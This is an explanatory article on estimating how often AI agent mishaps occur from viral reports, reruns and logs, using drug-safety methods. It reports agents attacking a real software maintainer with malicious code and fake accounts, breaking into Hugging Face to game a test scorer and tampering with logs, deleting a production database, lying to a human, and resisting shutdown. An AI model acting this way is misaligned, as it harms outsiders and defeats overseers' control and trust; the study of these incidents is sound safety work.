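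The OECD monitor counts events in the news, each of which can cover anything from one mishap to hundreds, so its total is not a count of individual mishaps. The PocketOS deletion is one entry, and so is the announcement of more than 300 incidents in July. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) combines separate test escapes by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot.

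The monitor also shows incidents as a percentage of all AI news, which corrects for the growth of AI news. The OECD comments that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a percentage. This percentage does not measure safety, however. If coverage of AI companies' stock prices doubles, the percentage falls even though agents behave as before.

| Source of reports | What gets in easily | What tends to be missing |
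|---|---|---|
| Posts on X | Striking behaviour that a developer can show in a screenshot | Mishaps at firms that forbid sharing, and failures nobody noticed |
| News reports | Serious harm, well-known companies and human stories | Near misses and technical faults |

Combining public posts and news reports would cover more of what can go wrong, but it would not produce a failure rate. Duplicate reports of the same incident would need to be merged, and incidents that neither source covers would still be missing.

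### Lessons from drug side effects

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method with the Yellow Card scheme, which lets people in Britain report suspected reactions to medicines. The regulator cannot be sure that every report is right, but a cluster of reports can reveal a problem that nobody knew to look for.

Publicity is a well-known difficulty with such schemes. Suppose that 100,000 people take a tablet and 2,000 of them have headaches each month, as they would without it. Ten of the 2,000 report a reaction. A television programme then links the tablet to headaches, and the next month 200 people report one. Reports have risen twentyfold, but the number of headaches has not changed, so the rise is not independent evidence that the tablet causes them.

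In the summer of 2026, news outlets covered a hacking campaign by hundreds of agents and several cases of agents escaping from tests. Users who read these stories may have become quicker to interpret their own agents' mistakes as disobedience and to post about them.

Drug safety specialists have a way to get some information from reports without knowing how many people take each drug. They compare the mix of complaints, using the proportional reporting ratio:

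ratio = (share of this drug's reports that mention the reaction) / (share of other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose that 40 of 100 reports about one agent concern deleted files, compared with 60 of 300 reports about all the others. The ratio of these proportions is 0.40 / 0.20, or 2. If the agent had more users, it would have more reports of every kind, and the ratio would stay the same. But the ratio would rise if a story about the agent deleting files went viral, or if its users gave it more access to files. A high ratio is therefore a reason to test the agent, but it doesn't by itself prove that the agent is more prone to deleting files.

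Researchers can also look for the effect of publicity. If reports of deleted emails jumped after the Meta researcher's story spread, while reports of faked test results stayed level, publicity would be a likely cause. Publicity would be a weaker explanation if both had been rising together since before the story.

### Data that would settle the matter

AI companies hold most of the missing information. In September 2026, *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, far more than the public has seen. But even with more episodes, the public can't work out how often such behaviour occurs unless the companies also disclose how many sessions the episodes came from.

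Anthropic has published one count that includes the number of cases searched. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. A fourth incident was in a set of transcripts the search had missed, so dividing four by 141,000 would be wrong. The rate also applies only to this kind of test, and cannot be carried over to people using AI agents to tidy their shared drives.

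To explain a rise like the one on X, a company would need to publish three things for each month:

- the number of agent sessions, broken down by model, length and the permissions users had granted
- the failure rate in a random sample of those sessions, graded by the same standard every time
- the share of the failures in the sample that users had noticed and reported

Random sampling removes the effect of publicity, because a session can enter the sample whether or not its user was alarmed. An automated grader could count failures without anyone publishing private conversations. The samples would need to be large to detect smaller increases. If one session in 1,000 fails, a sample of 20,000 will contain about 20 failures. A 4.9-fold increase would bring that to 98, far more than chance would be likely to produce. A 1.63-fold increase would bring it to about 33, and chance could produce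 that difference. With 100,000 sessions a month, the figures would be 100 and 163, and the increase would be clear.

Breaking down failure rates by session length and permissions matters because the jobs people give agents change. An agent that works for six hours has more chances to go wrong than one that works for ten minutes, so failures per session can rise while failures per action fall. If the rate rises among sessions of the same length, with the same permissions and similar tasks, the models have probably become more prone to fail. If it rises only in the overall figures, people are probably giving agents longer or riskier work.

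## Rerunning an incident to find how often it happens

Outsiders cannot draw a random sample of a company's agent sessions, but anyone who can still run the model can recreate the situation that led to a mishap and count how often it happens again. The architects could copy their shared drive, give the agent its original instruction to free up space, and run it 40 times. If it deleted the folder of surveys without opening it in 22 runs, the estimated rate for this job would be 55%. They could then change one thing, such as adding "check that a copy exists first" to the instruction, and run it 40 more times. If the agent deleted the folder unopened in only six of those runs, the new wording would almost certainly be the reason.

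Repeated runs differ because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. A small early difference, such as which folder an agent opens first, can change everything it does afterwards. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) tested 14 models and found that newer ones were much more accurate than older ones but barely more consistent from one run to the next. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what an agent typically does, whether the run goes well or badly.

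### Nine runs out of 43

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them access to the real internet and turned off some of their safeguards. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations.

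Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

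AISI had run the same challenge many times, so it could estimate how often the incident happens. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. If AISI had run the challenge only once with this model, it would have had about a four in five chance of seeing no unsanctioned action.

Counting how often the behaviour happened could not explain it. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the agent had honestly mistaken a person for a character, better information should have stopped it, which AISI could test by rerunning the attack with that information.

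### Resuming from just before the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's reruns, which did not start the challenge from the beginning.

1. An agent on a long job produces more text than a model can take in at once, so its software replaces the record with a summary from time to time. The researchers generated such a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.
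2. They corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, or that real people would suffer the consequences.
3. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI system made up realistic results for its commands, so nothing reached the internet.
4. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

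Each model had 25 runs at each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

With about four clarifications that the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the clarifications did not make it less likely to attack, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs that had 16 of them. Honest confusion about whether the maintainer was real therefore does not explain the attack well.

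The researchers then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it continued in only three of 25 runs. One of the earlier clarifications had already put the maintainer out of scope, so the direct order probably mattered more than the information. Three in 25 is still a lot for an agent with an explicit order, but the summary still contained parts of the original attack plan, so the model's notes were contradictory.

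These rates measure how often Mythos 5 continues once it has chosen a target and prepared an attack, not how often it attacks strangers overall. In most of the 43 original runs, it took no unsanctioned action. The reruns also don't show which clarification matters most, because the researchers varied how many they added and chose which ones at random.

The reruns gave some evidence about why Mythos 5 called its targets simulated. It often argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model in the comparison, and the arguments always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real.

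In the 25 runs with 16 clarifications, the researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to explain this. Claude Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during each run. It judged that the evidence pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, towards a link in one, and neither way in six.

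Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. They suspect that training rewarded it for finishing tasks this way, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect. Much of that evidence consists of the model's own statements, which do not reliably show what caused its behaviour. The finding that it attacked regardless of the clarifications does not depend on those statements.

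### Eight models in 100 scenarios

To find out whether the problem went beyond one incident, AISI built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a stated target. Every run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. The researchers counted how often a model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The last column of the table shows the main reason models gave in their reasoning for not going through with an attack.

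| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
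| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to fail. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might expect to succeed, and so attack. GPT-5.5 also often continued the attack in the reruns of the original incident, where Mythos 5 had already done the preparation, so an agent that never starts an attack may still continue one that another agent began.

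The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended, in only 2% of runs. The newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment. Anthropic knows more about how it trained the models, but it has an interest in showing that its training works.

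Comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it does not would help a little, but a model might recognise a test without writing that down. Scenarios that are harder to tell from real work would give better evidence.

The two organisations largely agree about Mythos 5's conduct. Anthropic considered it severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They shared transcripts and discussed their findings during the work, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

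In September, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But in 89% of runs, Astra correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated. If it attacked because it knew that nobody could be hurt, 32% overstates how often it would attack on the real internet. Recognising a simulation can therefore make a model look worse than it is, the opposite of what can happen when a model recognises an alignment test.

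Järviniemi and colleagues still advise against dismissing bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 thought so when it attacked a real person. OpenAI also found that in 0.76% of its internal traffic, which was real work, models wrote that they were in a simulation.

### When nothing happens again

Suppose that investigators rerun an incident 30 times and the agent behaves well every time. They might be tempted to call the original a fluke. If the true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

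(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

An agent that misbehaves in 9.5% of runs would still complete 30 runs without a mishap one time in 20. At that rate, a company that gives the agent 1,000 such jobs a week would see about 95 mishaps a week. If no run has a mishap, the upper limit on the mishap rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs, an approximation that works well for more than about 30 runs.

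| Clean reruns | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The investigators should count only the reruns, which are a fair sample of what happens under the restored conditions. The original run is being studied only because something went wrong in it, so including it would inflate the rate. If all 30 reruns were clean, for example, adding the original would raise the observed rate from zero to about 3% (one in 31).

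The same calculation works for an agent that misbehaves in every rerun. Mythos 5 continued its attack in all 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%.

Runs are often less independent than the formula assumes. Opus 5.5 had 300 runs without an attack, which would put its attack rate below 1%, but those runs came from 100 scenarios run three times each. If the scenario alone determined whether a model attacked, the repeat runs would add no information, and the upper limit would be 3%. Neither limit applies to other kinds of scenarios.

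### Working from logs

Investigators who cannot rerun an incident have to rely on the records the agents left. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR examined the records at OpenAI's offices over six days, without payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

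The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring system worked, so that it would not reject answers they could already produce. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. This evidence from the logs does not fit well with OpenAI's account, relayed in early reporting by The Decoder, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test.

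Early reports could easily miss this, because both motives lead to the same break-in. The order of events distinguishes the motives, since agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. Readers also needed the agents' own words. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's technical report, unlike METR's, quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning.

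The logs also showed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were reading each other's messages, so one persuasive post could have recruited hundreds of them. For estimating a rate, the whole episode is therefore closer to one run than to 1,200, and the 58% share that joined is not a sound estimate of such an agent's chance of joining an attack.

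METR could not rerun the incident because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and closed it to researchers. So METR could work out what the agents did and probably why, but not how often a new group of agents would do the same, or whether they would have stopped if the test had scored them differently.

Logs can be unreliable too. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Investigators should compare transcripts with a record the agent could not alter, such as the logs of the service it attacked.

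Unlike reruns, a search of logs can show how often something happened in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that was widened to roughly 481 million transcripts after an earlier one missed a case of unauthorised access. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is not a useful rate, because in most of those sessions the agent probably had no way to reach an outside system. All four incidents came from tests by one partner in which Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access.

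### Lost context, new versions and chosen cases

A rerun is more useful the more closely it restores the original conditions. AISI had the full transcript, but its reruns still started from an edited summary and used simulated replies from the outside world. Investigators have much less information about most public incidents. Anyone who tried to rerun the PocketOS deletion from Crane's post would have to guess the agent's instructions and approval settings. If thirty runs produced no deletion, that might only mean the guess was wrong. It helps to check first that the agent reaches the same situation, which in the PocketOS case was a credential mismatch and a token it was never meant to use.

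The agent may also have changed since the incident. A company can replace a model, or alter its standing instructions and tools, without changing the product's name. If a rerun in October goes well after an incident in April, the company may have fixed the fault, or the conditions may differ in some way nobody recorded. Running the old and new versions side by side would help show which explanation is right, if the old version is still available. Developers could make this possible by saving the exact version and settings whenever they open an investigation.

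Investigators also choose which incidents to rerun, and they are likely to choose the dramatic ones. They would probably not rebuild the architects' drive 40 times over a folder that an employee had restored after lunch, so outcome bias can affect which rates get measured. AISI's 100 scenarios are broader than a single incident, but the researchers designed them around the same kind of attack, so 60% is not Mythos 5's rate of misconduct in ordinary work.

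The choice of cases to rerun can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose a company uses an agent for 1,000 different jobs, each with a 1% chance of going wrong. In one round, about ten go wrong. If investigators rerun each of those ten jobs 30 times, about seven will show no recurrence, and the company may dismiss them as flukes. But about ten jobs, mostly different ones, will go wrong in the next round. The company would learn more by pooling the 300 reruns, which should contain about three mishaps, and by rerunning some randomly chosen jobs that had gone well.

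## Deciding how far a report should change a threat model

Most people who read about an agent's mishap cannot rerun it or search a company's logs. They have to decide from one report how much to change their view of what agents are likely to do.

### What one incident can establish

A single verified incident is enough to show that a failure is possible. The PocketOS incident showed that an agent can delete a live database with a token it found in an unrelated file. A good record can also show how the failure happened and which safeguard didn't work. Railway closed the gap in its API within days, without knowing how many other agents had nearly caused the same loss.

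One incident cannot show how often something happens. *The clinical case report* (Nissen and Wynn, 2014), a review of the strengths and limits of medical reports on individual patients, describes such cases as a numerator without a denominator. A single incident also cannot show a trend, because that takes at least two rates measured in the same way.

A single report also doesn't reveal a stable motive. An agent that hides one mistake may have a general tendency to hide mistakes, or something in that day's instructions may have led to it. Sometimes the motive is a person's. Waqas (2026), in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*, reports that an engineer at Railway admitted testing agents on a competitor, Primcloud. Primcloud's founder says the agents looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network, though no data was lost. Because a person aimed the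 agents at Primcloud, the case is weak evidence of what agents do on their own initiative.

Researchers can often recreate an incident, but this mostly shows that it can happen, and how. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a collection of 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The researchers verified 244 of them and attempted 108 replications of 96 incidents. In 51 replications, the main runs did not reproduce the incident. Models then read the transcripts to work out why, and changes based on their diagnoses reproduced the incident in 39 of the 51. A failed replication therefore often meant that the researchers had not yet found the right conditions. But when researchers adjust the conditions until an incident happens again, the result doesn't measure how often it happens.

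### Stories that arrive because they spread

People usually hear of an incident because the story went viral, and this limits what they can learn from it. Suppose that an agent session goes wrong in some particular way with probability *p*, and that each such failure becomes a viral story with probability *q*. The chance that a session produces a viral story is then *pq*. If there are *n* independent sessions, the chance of at least one viral story is:

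P(at least one story) = 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

Suppose the failure happens in either 1 in 10,000 sessions or 1 in a million, and 1 failure in 100 goes viral. The table shows how strongly a viral story favours the higher rate, and how confident a reader who started at 50% should become in that rate.

| Sessions | Chance of a story if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of a story if the rate is 1 in a million | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate after hearing a story |
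|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 95 | 99% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | 9.5% | 10.5 | 91% |
| 100 million | Almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

When few people used agents, a viral failure was good evidence that failures were common. Across a billion sessions, such a story is almost certain to appear whether failures are common or rare, so hearing one doesn't help the reader judge which is true. A billion is a plausible number, since Anthropic alone searched about 481 million transcripts in one investigation.

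Counting viral stories would help a little. With a billion sessions, the higher rate should produce about 1,000 stories and the lower one about ten. But the formula contains *p* and *q* only as a product, so ten stories would also fit the higher rate if just one failure in 10,000 went viral. Nobody has measured the share of failures that go viral.

The share of failures that get reported also depends on the outcome. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the route into a public database to a funnel. Someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure and then report it. Sudden, dramatic and novel harms to vocal English speakers are especially likely to reach the database. By contrast, a credit-scoring model in another language that penalises people in certain postcodes may never be reported. For the architects' agent, *p* is the same whether or not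 the surveys are lost, but *q* is far higher when they are. Failures that a safeguard stops are even less visible because, as Kumar and colleagues note, people seldom report controls that work.

Publicity alone can also raise the number of reports, an effect known in drug safety as notoriety bias, according to *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people. Stories of agents deleting files are now familiar. Fadilpašić's report describes the loss of 48,000 files, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes the loss of a year of lecture notes. One more such story should barely change anyone's estimate of how often agents delete files.

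The absence of a viral story can be more informative than the presence of one. If there had been 10 million sessions and no viral story, the higher rate would be very hard to believe, because it would produce that result only about once in 22,000 times. The lower rate would produce it about 90% of the time. This reasoning works only for failures that people notice and share, so a lack of stories about agents quietly faking test results is little reassurance that it isn't happening.

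### Details that still carry weight

Even when a story was bound to appear, its details can be evidence if they are more likely under one hypothesis than another. Suppose a viral post shows that an agent deleted a folder and then changed its own log. Agents of this kind might be merely careless, or they might conceal their mistakes. If a careless agent changes the log after 1% of such deletions, perhaps while tidying other files, and a concealing agent does so after 30%, the likelihood ratio is 30 in favor of concealment, however many sessions there were.

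However, people are more likely to share the story if it includes the altered log. If that detail makes a story 50 times as likely to spread, the share of viral deletion stories that include it would be:

- if agents are careless: (0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99) ≈ 0.34
- if agents conceal mistakes: (0.30 × 50) / (0.30 × 50 + 0.70) ≈ 0.96

The likelihood ratio falls from 30 to about 2.8. A detail that is merely unusual for a careless agent loses most of its value as evidence, because among millions of sessions the unusual cases are the ones people hear about.

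A detail is much stronger evidence if a careless agent would almost never produce it. Suppose the agent removed only the log lines that recorded the deletion. If a careless agent did this after one deletion in 10,000, and the other figures stayed the same, the likelihood ratio would be about 190. Readers should therefore ask how often an innocent cause would produce exactly what the record shows, rather than how sinister the record looks.

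Doctors face a similar problem when they judge whether a drug caused one patient's reaction. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)'s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes a scale from the WHO's drug monitoring centre. On this scale, a drug is the "probable" cause if the timing fits and no other drug or disease explains the reaction, but only a "possible" cause if another explanation also fits. The Naranjo scale scores the answers to ten questions. In *Polymyalgia Rheumatica (PMR) and Polymyalgia Rheumatica-like (PMR-like) Manifestations in Cancer Patients*, ruling out other causes earns two points on that scale, while objective confirmation and improvement after stopping the drug earn one each.

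Similar questions help establish the cause of a single agent mishap. Could a person or another program have caused the damage? Did the behaviour stop when someone removed a permission or an instruction? Does the account match a log that the agent could not edit? The answers don't show how often such mishaps happen.

### The sceptics' case

Some critics think that AI safety researchers routinely read too much into striking examples. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute base this criticism on the history of ape language research. In the 1960s and 1970s, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". This looked like a new phrase made from known words, but researchers recorded the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance.

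Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to teach a chimpanzee called Nim to use language, eventually documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs, but most of it repeated a request for an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, and his analysis led to the collapse of the field.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in a well-known story about GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In it, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind to explain why it needed help. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, which the model could not do. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

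Summerfield and colleagues also argue that many experiments lack a proper comparison. When researchers tell a model both to finish some maths problems and to shut itself down, it sometimes keeps working. This sounds like resistance to human control, but a model might waver in the same way if given conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend, and nobody would see that as a threat. The researchers may also be biased. Summerfield and colleagues note that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers, and that people who sincerely worry about a danger tend to see it in ambiguous behaviour.

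Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project, puts more weight on incentives. He compares AI safety researchers to doctoral students who have wasted their time unless they find a significant correlation. He says an experiment in which a model threatens someone attracts funding and front-page coverage, while a finding that models are just large computing systems that people build and manage does not. He also says that signs of autonomy disappear once researchers reveal the instructions and training behind a test. He would rather researchers study how particular products cause harm and who should pay for it.

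When a researcher looks through thousands of runs for alarming behaviour and publishes the best example, readers get the same skewed picture as a public that hears only about viral failures. With enough runs, an example will turn up even if the behaviour is extremely rare, so the example alone doesn't show how common the behaviour is. The remedy is to publish the number of runs along with the example.

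A source's incentives are a reason to ask for the record, but not evidence of what it contains. Mueller suspected that the attack on Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, might have been a laboratory experiment connected with Anthropic. The later account by the agent's anonymous owner does not support that suspicion. But Mueller also asked what instructions people had given the agent, which proved to be the most important question in the case. Incentives also vary by source, since a safety researcher may benefit from an alarming story and a software vendor from a reassuring one.

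Better methods do not always produce reassuring results. Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to report how often a behaviour occurs, under what conditions, and compared with what. Their institute later did this by rerunning Mythos 5's attack with and without an explicit order to stop, and the results were more worrying than the original anecdote.

### When one case is enough

A single case can refute a claim that something never happens. If a company says that its agent never acts outside its instructions, one verified exception proves it wrong, even without a control group. One case can also establish a capability, if the behaviour is too elaborate to be luck. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use individual transcripts partly to show that behaviours previously seen only in experiments also occur in ordinary use.

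The case has to be real, however. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that agents can do some surprising thing, and that a report of it would certainly appear if they could. If there is a 10% chance of such a report appearing anyway, through a hoax or a misunderstanding, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the report should raise the researcher's estimate from 5% to about 34%. If complete logs reduce the chance of a false report to 1%, the ratio becomes 100 and the estimate rises to about 84%. The story of the Air Force drone that killed its operator would have failed this check, because there was no simulation and therefore no logs.

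Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst-case risks, but insist on replication before anyone infers a tendency. They compare an AI model to a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would show that the player cheats. On this view, a single case can still show that something is possible.

People may need to act on a severe risk before they know how common it is. Summerfield and colleagues warn that judging evidence by the importance of the possible outcome leads to groupthink. That is a good reason not to inflate a probability, but a low probability can still justify action. Suppose an irreversible deletion would cost a company $400,000, and a separate backup costs $1,000 a year and would prevent nearly all such losses. The backup is worth buying if the yearly chance of an irreversible deletion is above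 0.25%, so the company doesn't need to know whether the chance is 0.5% or 5%. If banning agents would cost $100,000 a year in lost work, the chance would have to exceed 25% to justify a ban, and a viral story is far too little evidence of that.

### What medicine learned about single cases

Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, argues that medical case reports and case series are very good at detecting something new but less reliable as a guide to treatment. He cites a 1982 review of 47 anecdotal reports of drug side effects, 35 of which were found to be "clearly correct" on further investigation. He calls this record amazingly good, but found no sign that anyone had repeated the study.

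Many reports never get further investigation. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for later research on 56 suspected side effects from databases of reports and found no study that confirmed any of them. Loke's earlier research had followed up 63 published case reports. Almost six years after publication, 52 had not been evaluated in detail, and controlled studies had supported only three. Researchers had barely examined most of the other 60, so the lack of support does not mean they were wrong.

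Case reports also miss small effects. Vandenbroucke describes a "rule of four", by which a doctor or agency is likely to discover a workplace poison without a formal study only if at least four cases appear within a fairly short time and exposure makes the illness at least four times as likely. By the same reasoning, scattered posts might show that a new agent deletes files several times as often as its rivals, but not that it does so 20% more often.

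Drug companies and regulators have nevertheless often acted on case reports. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals. The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the later group contained only 26 drugs. Because the review covers only withdrawn drugs, it does not show how many case reports were false alarms. Withdrawing a drug on weak evidence can deprive patients of a treatment that works.

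Medicine's most famous example is a letter in *The Lancet* on 16 December 1961, the first published warning that thalidomide caused severe abnormalities in babies. Even this letter, though an important alert to doctors, could not have prompted the drug's withdrawal. Nissen and Wynn point out that the manufacturer had announced it two weeks earlier.

Nissen and Wynn note that in medicine nobody can repeat a natural case under identical conditions. A developer that has saved an agent's model, instructions and files can often come close, so a report about an agent should lead to a test more often than a report about a drug does.

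### Two completed incident records

A report should change the estimate for a particular step in a threat model, not a general sense of danger. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies could plausibly have been able and motivated to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating autonomously without people knowing. METR's list of incidents highlights those whose severity approached what starting one would require. But METR also judges that sustaining one against a determined effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities agents have shown. An incident can therefore raise the estimate for starting a rogue deployment without changing the estimate for sustaining one.

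A one-page record can keep these judgements separate. It needs a date so that readers know which corrections it includes. It should also name the belief the incident contradicts, as Vandenbroucke recommends for case reports. The table gives one record for PocketOS and one for Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer during a government test. The attack caused no known harm. The decision grades use the scale from −3 to 3.

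For PocketOS, the potential severity depends on whether Railway could be expected to recover the data. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. Railway answered that the cases were very different because its snapshot protected against the deletion of a whole volume. PocketOS might therefore have lost its data permanently if its agent had erased it from inside the database instead of deleting the volume.

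| Field | PocketOS deletion, April 2026 | Mythos 5 attack, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source quality | Good for the deletion and recovery, which both parties confirm. Poor for what led up to them, because the full transcript is not public. | Good. The testers had the full transcript, and the developer also investigated. |
| Decision | −2, provisionally. The agent used a token from an unrelated file and apparently did not check what it was deleting. | −3. The agent sent malicious code to a real project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. |
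| Actual harm | About two days without the latest three months of data, and disruption for customers. | None found. The maintainer refused the code. |
| Potential severity | Permanent loss of three months of bookings. | Malicious code reaching everyone who used the project. |
| Rate evidence | None. Similar stories are common, but nobody has published the number of sessions. | Unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs of one test, and attempted attacks in 60% of simulated runs. No rate for ordinary work. |
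| Threat-model step affected | Safeguards: the reach of access tokens, and backups that disappear with the original. | Propensity: whether a model will harm an outsider to complete a task. |

The PocketOS incident should hardly change a researcher's estimate of how often agents delete things without checking, since there were already similar cases and a viral story was likely at almost any plausible rate. It also should not change their estimate of how often agents scheme, because carelessness explains the known facts at least as well as scheming does.

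The report should have more effect on estimates about backups. If the architects kept their only backups with the same provider as their live files, they might reasonably raise the chance of having no usable backup from 5% to 10%. That would double their yearly risk of permanent loss from one in 400 to one in 200, until they had tested a restore or made a copy elsewhere. The estimate for Railway should have fallen since then, because API deletions now take effect only after 48 hours.

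The attack by Mythos 5 should change a researcher's threat model much more, although it did less harm. Suppose the researcher had put a 30% chance on this model usually continuing such an attack after learning that the target was a real person. In the reruns with the most clarifications, it continued all 25 times. Because those reruns began from an edited summary with the attack already prepared, the evidence is weaker than 25 out of 25 suggests. If there was a 10% chance that this set-up would produce the same result in a model that would normally have stopped, the likelihood ratio is at most 10, and the estimate should rise from 30% to at most about 81%.

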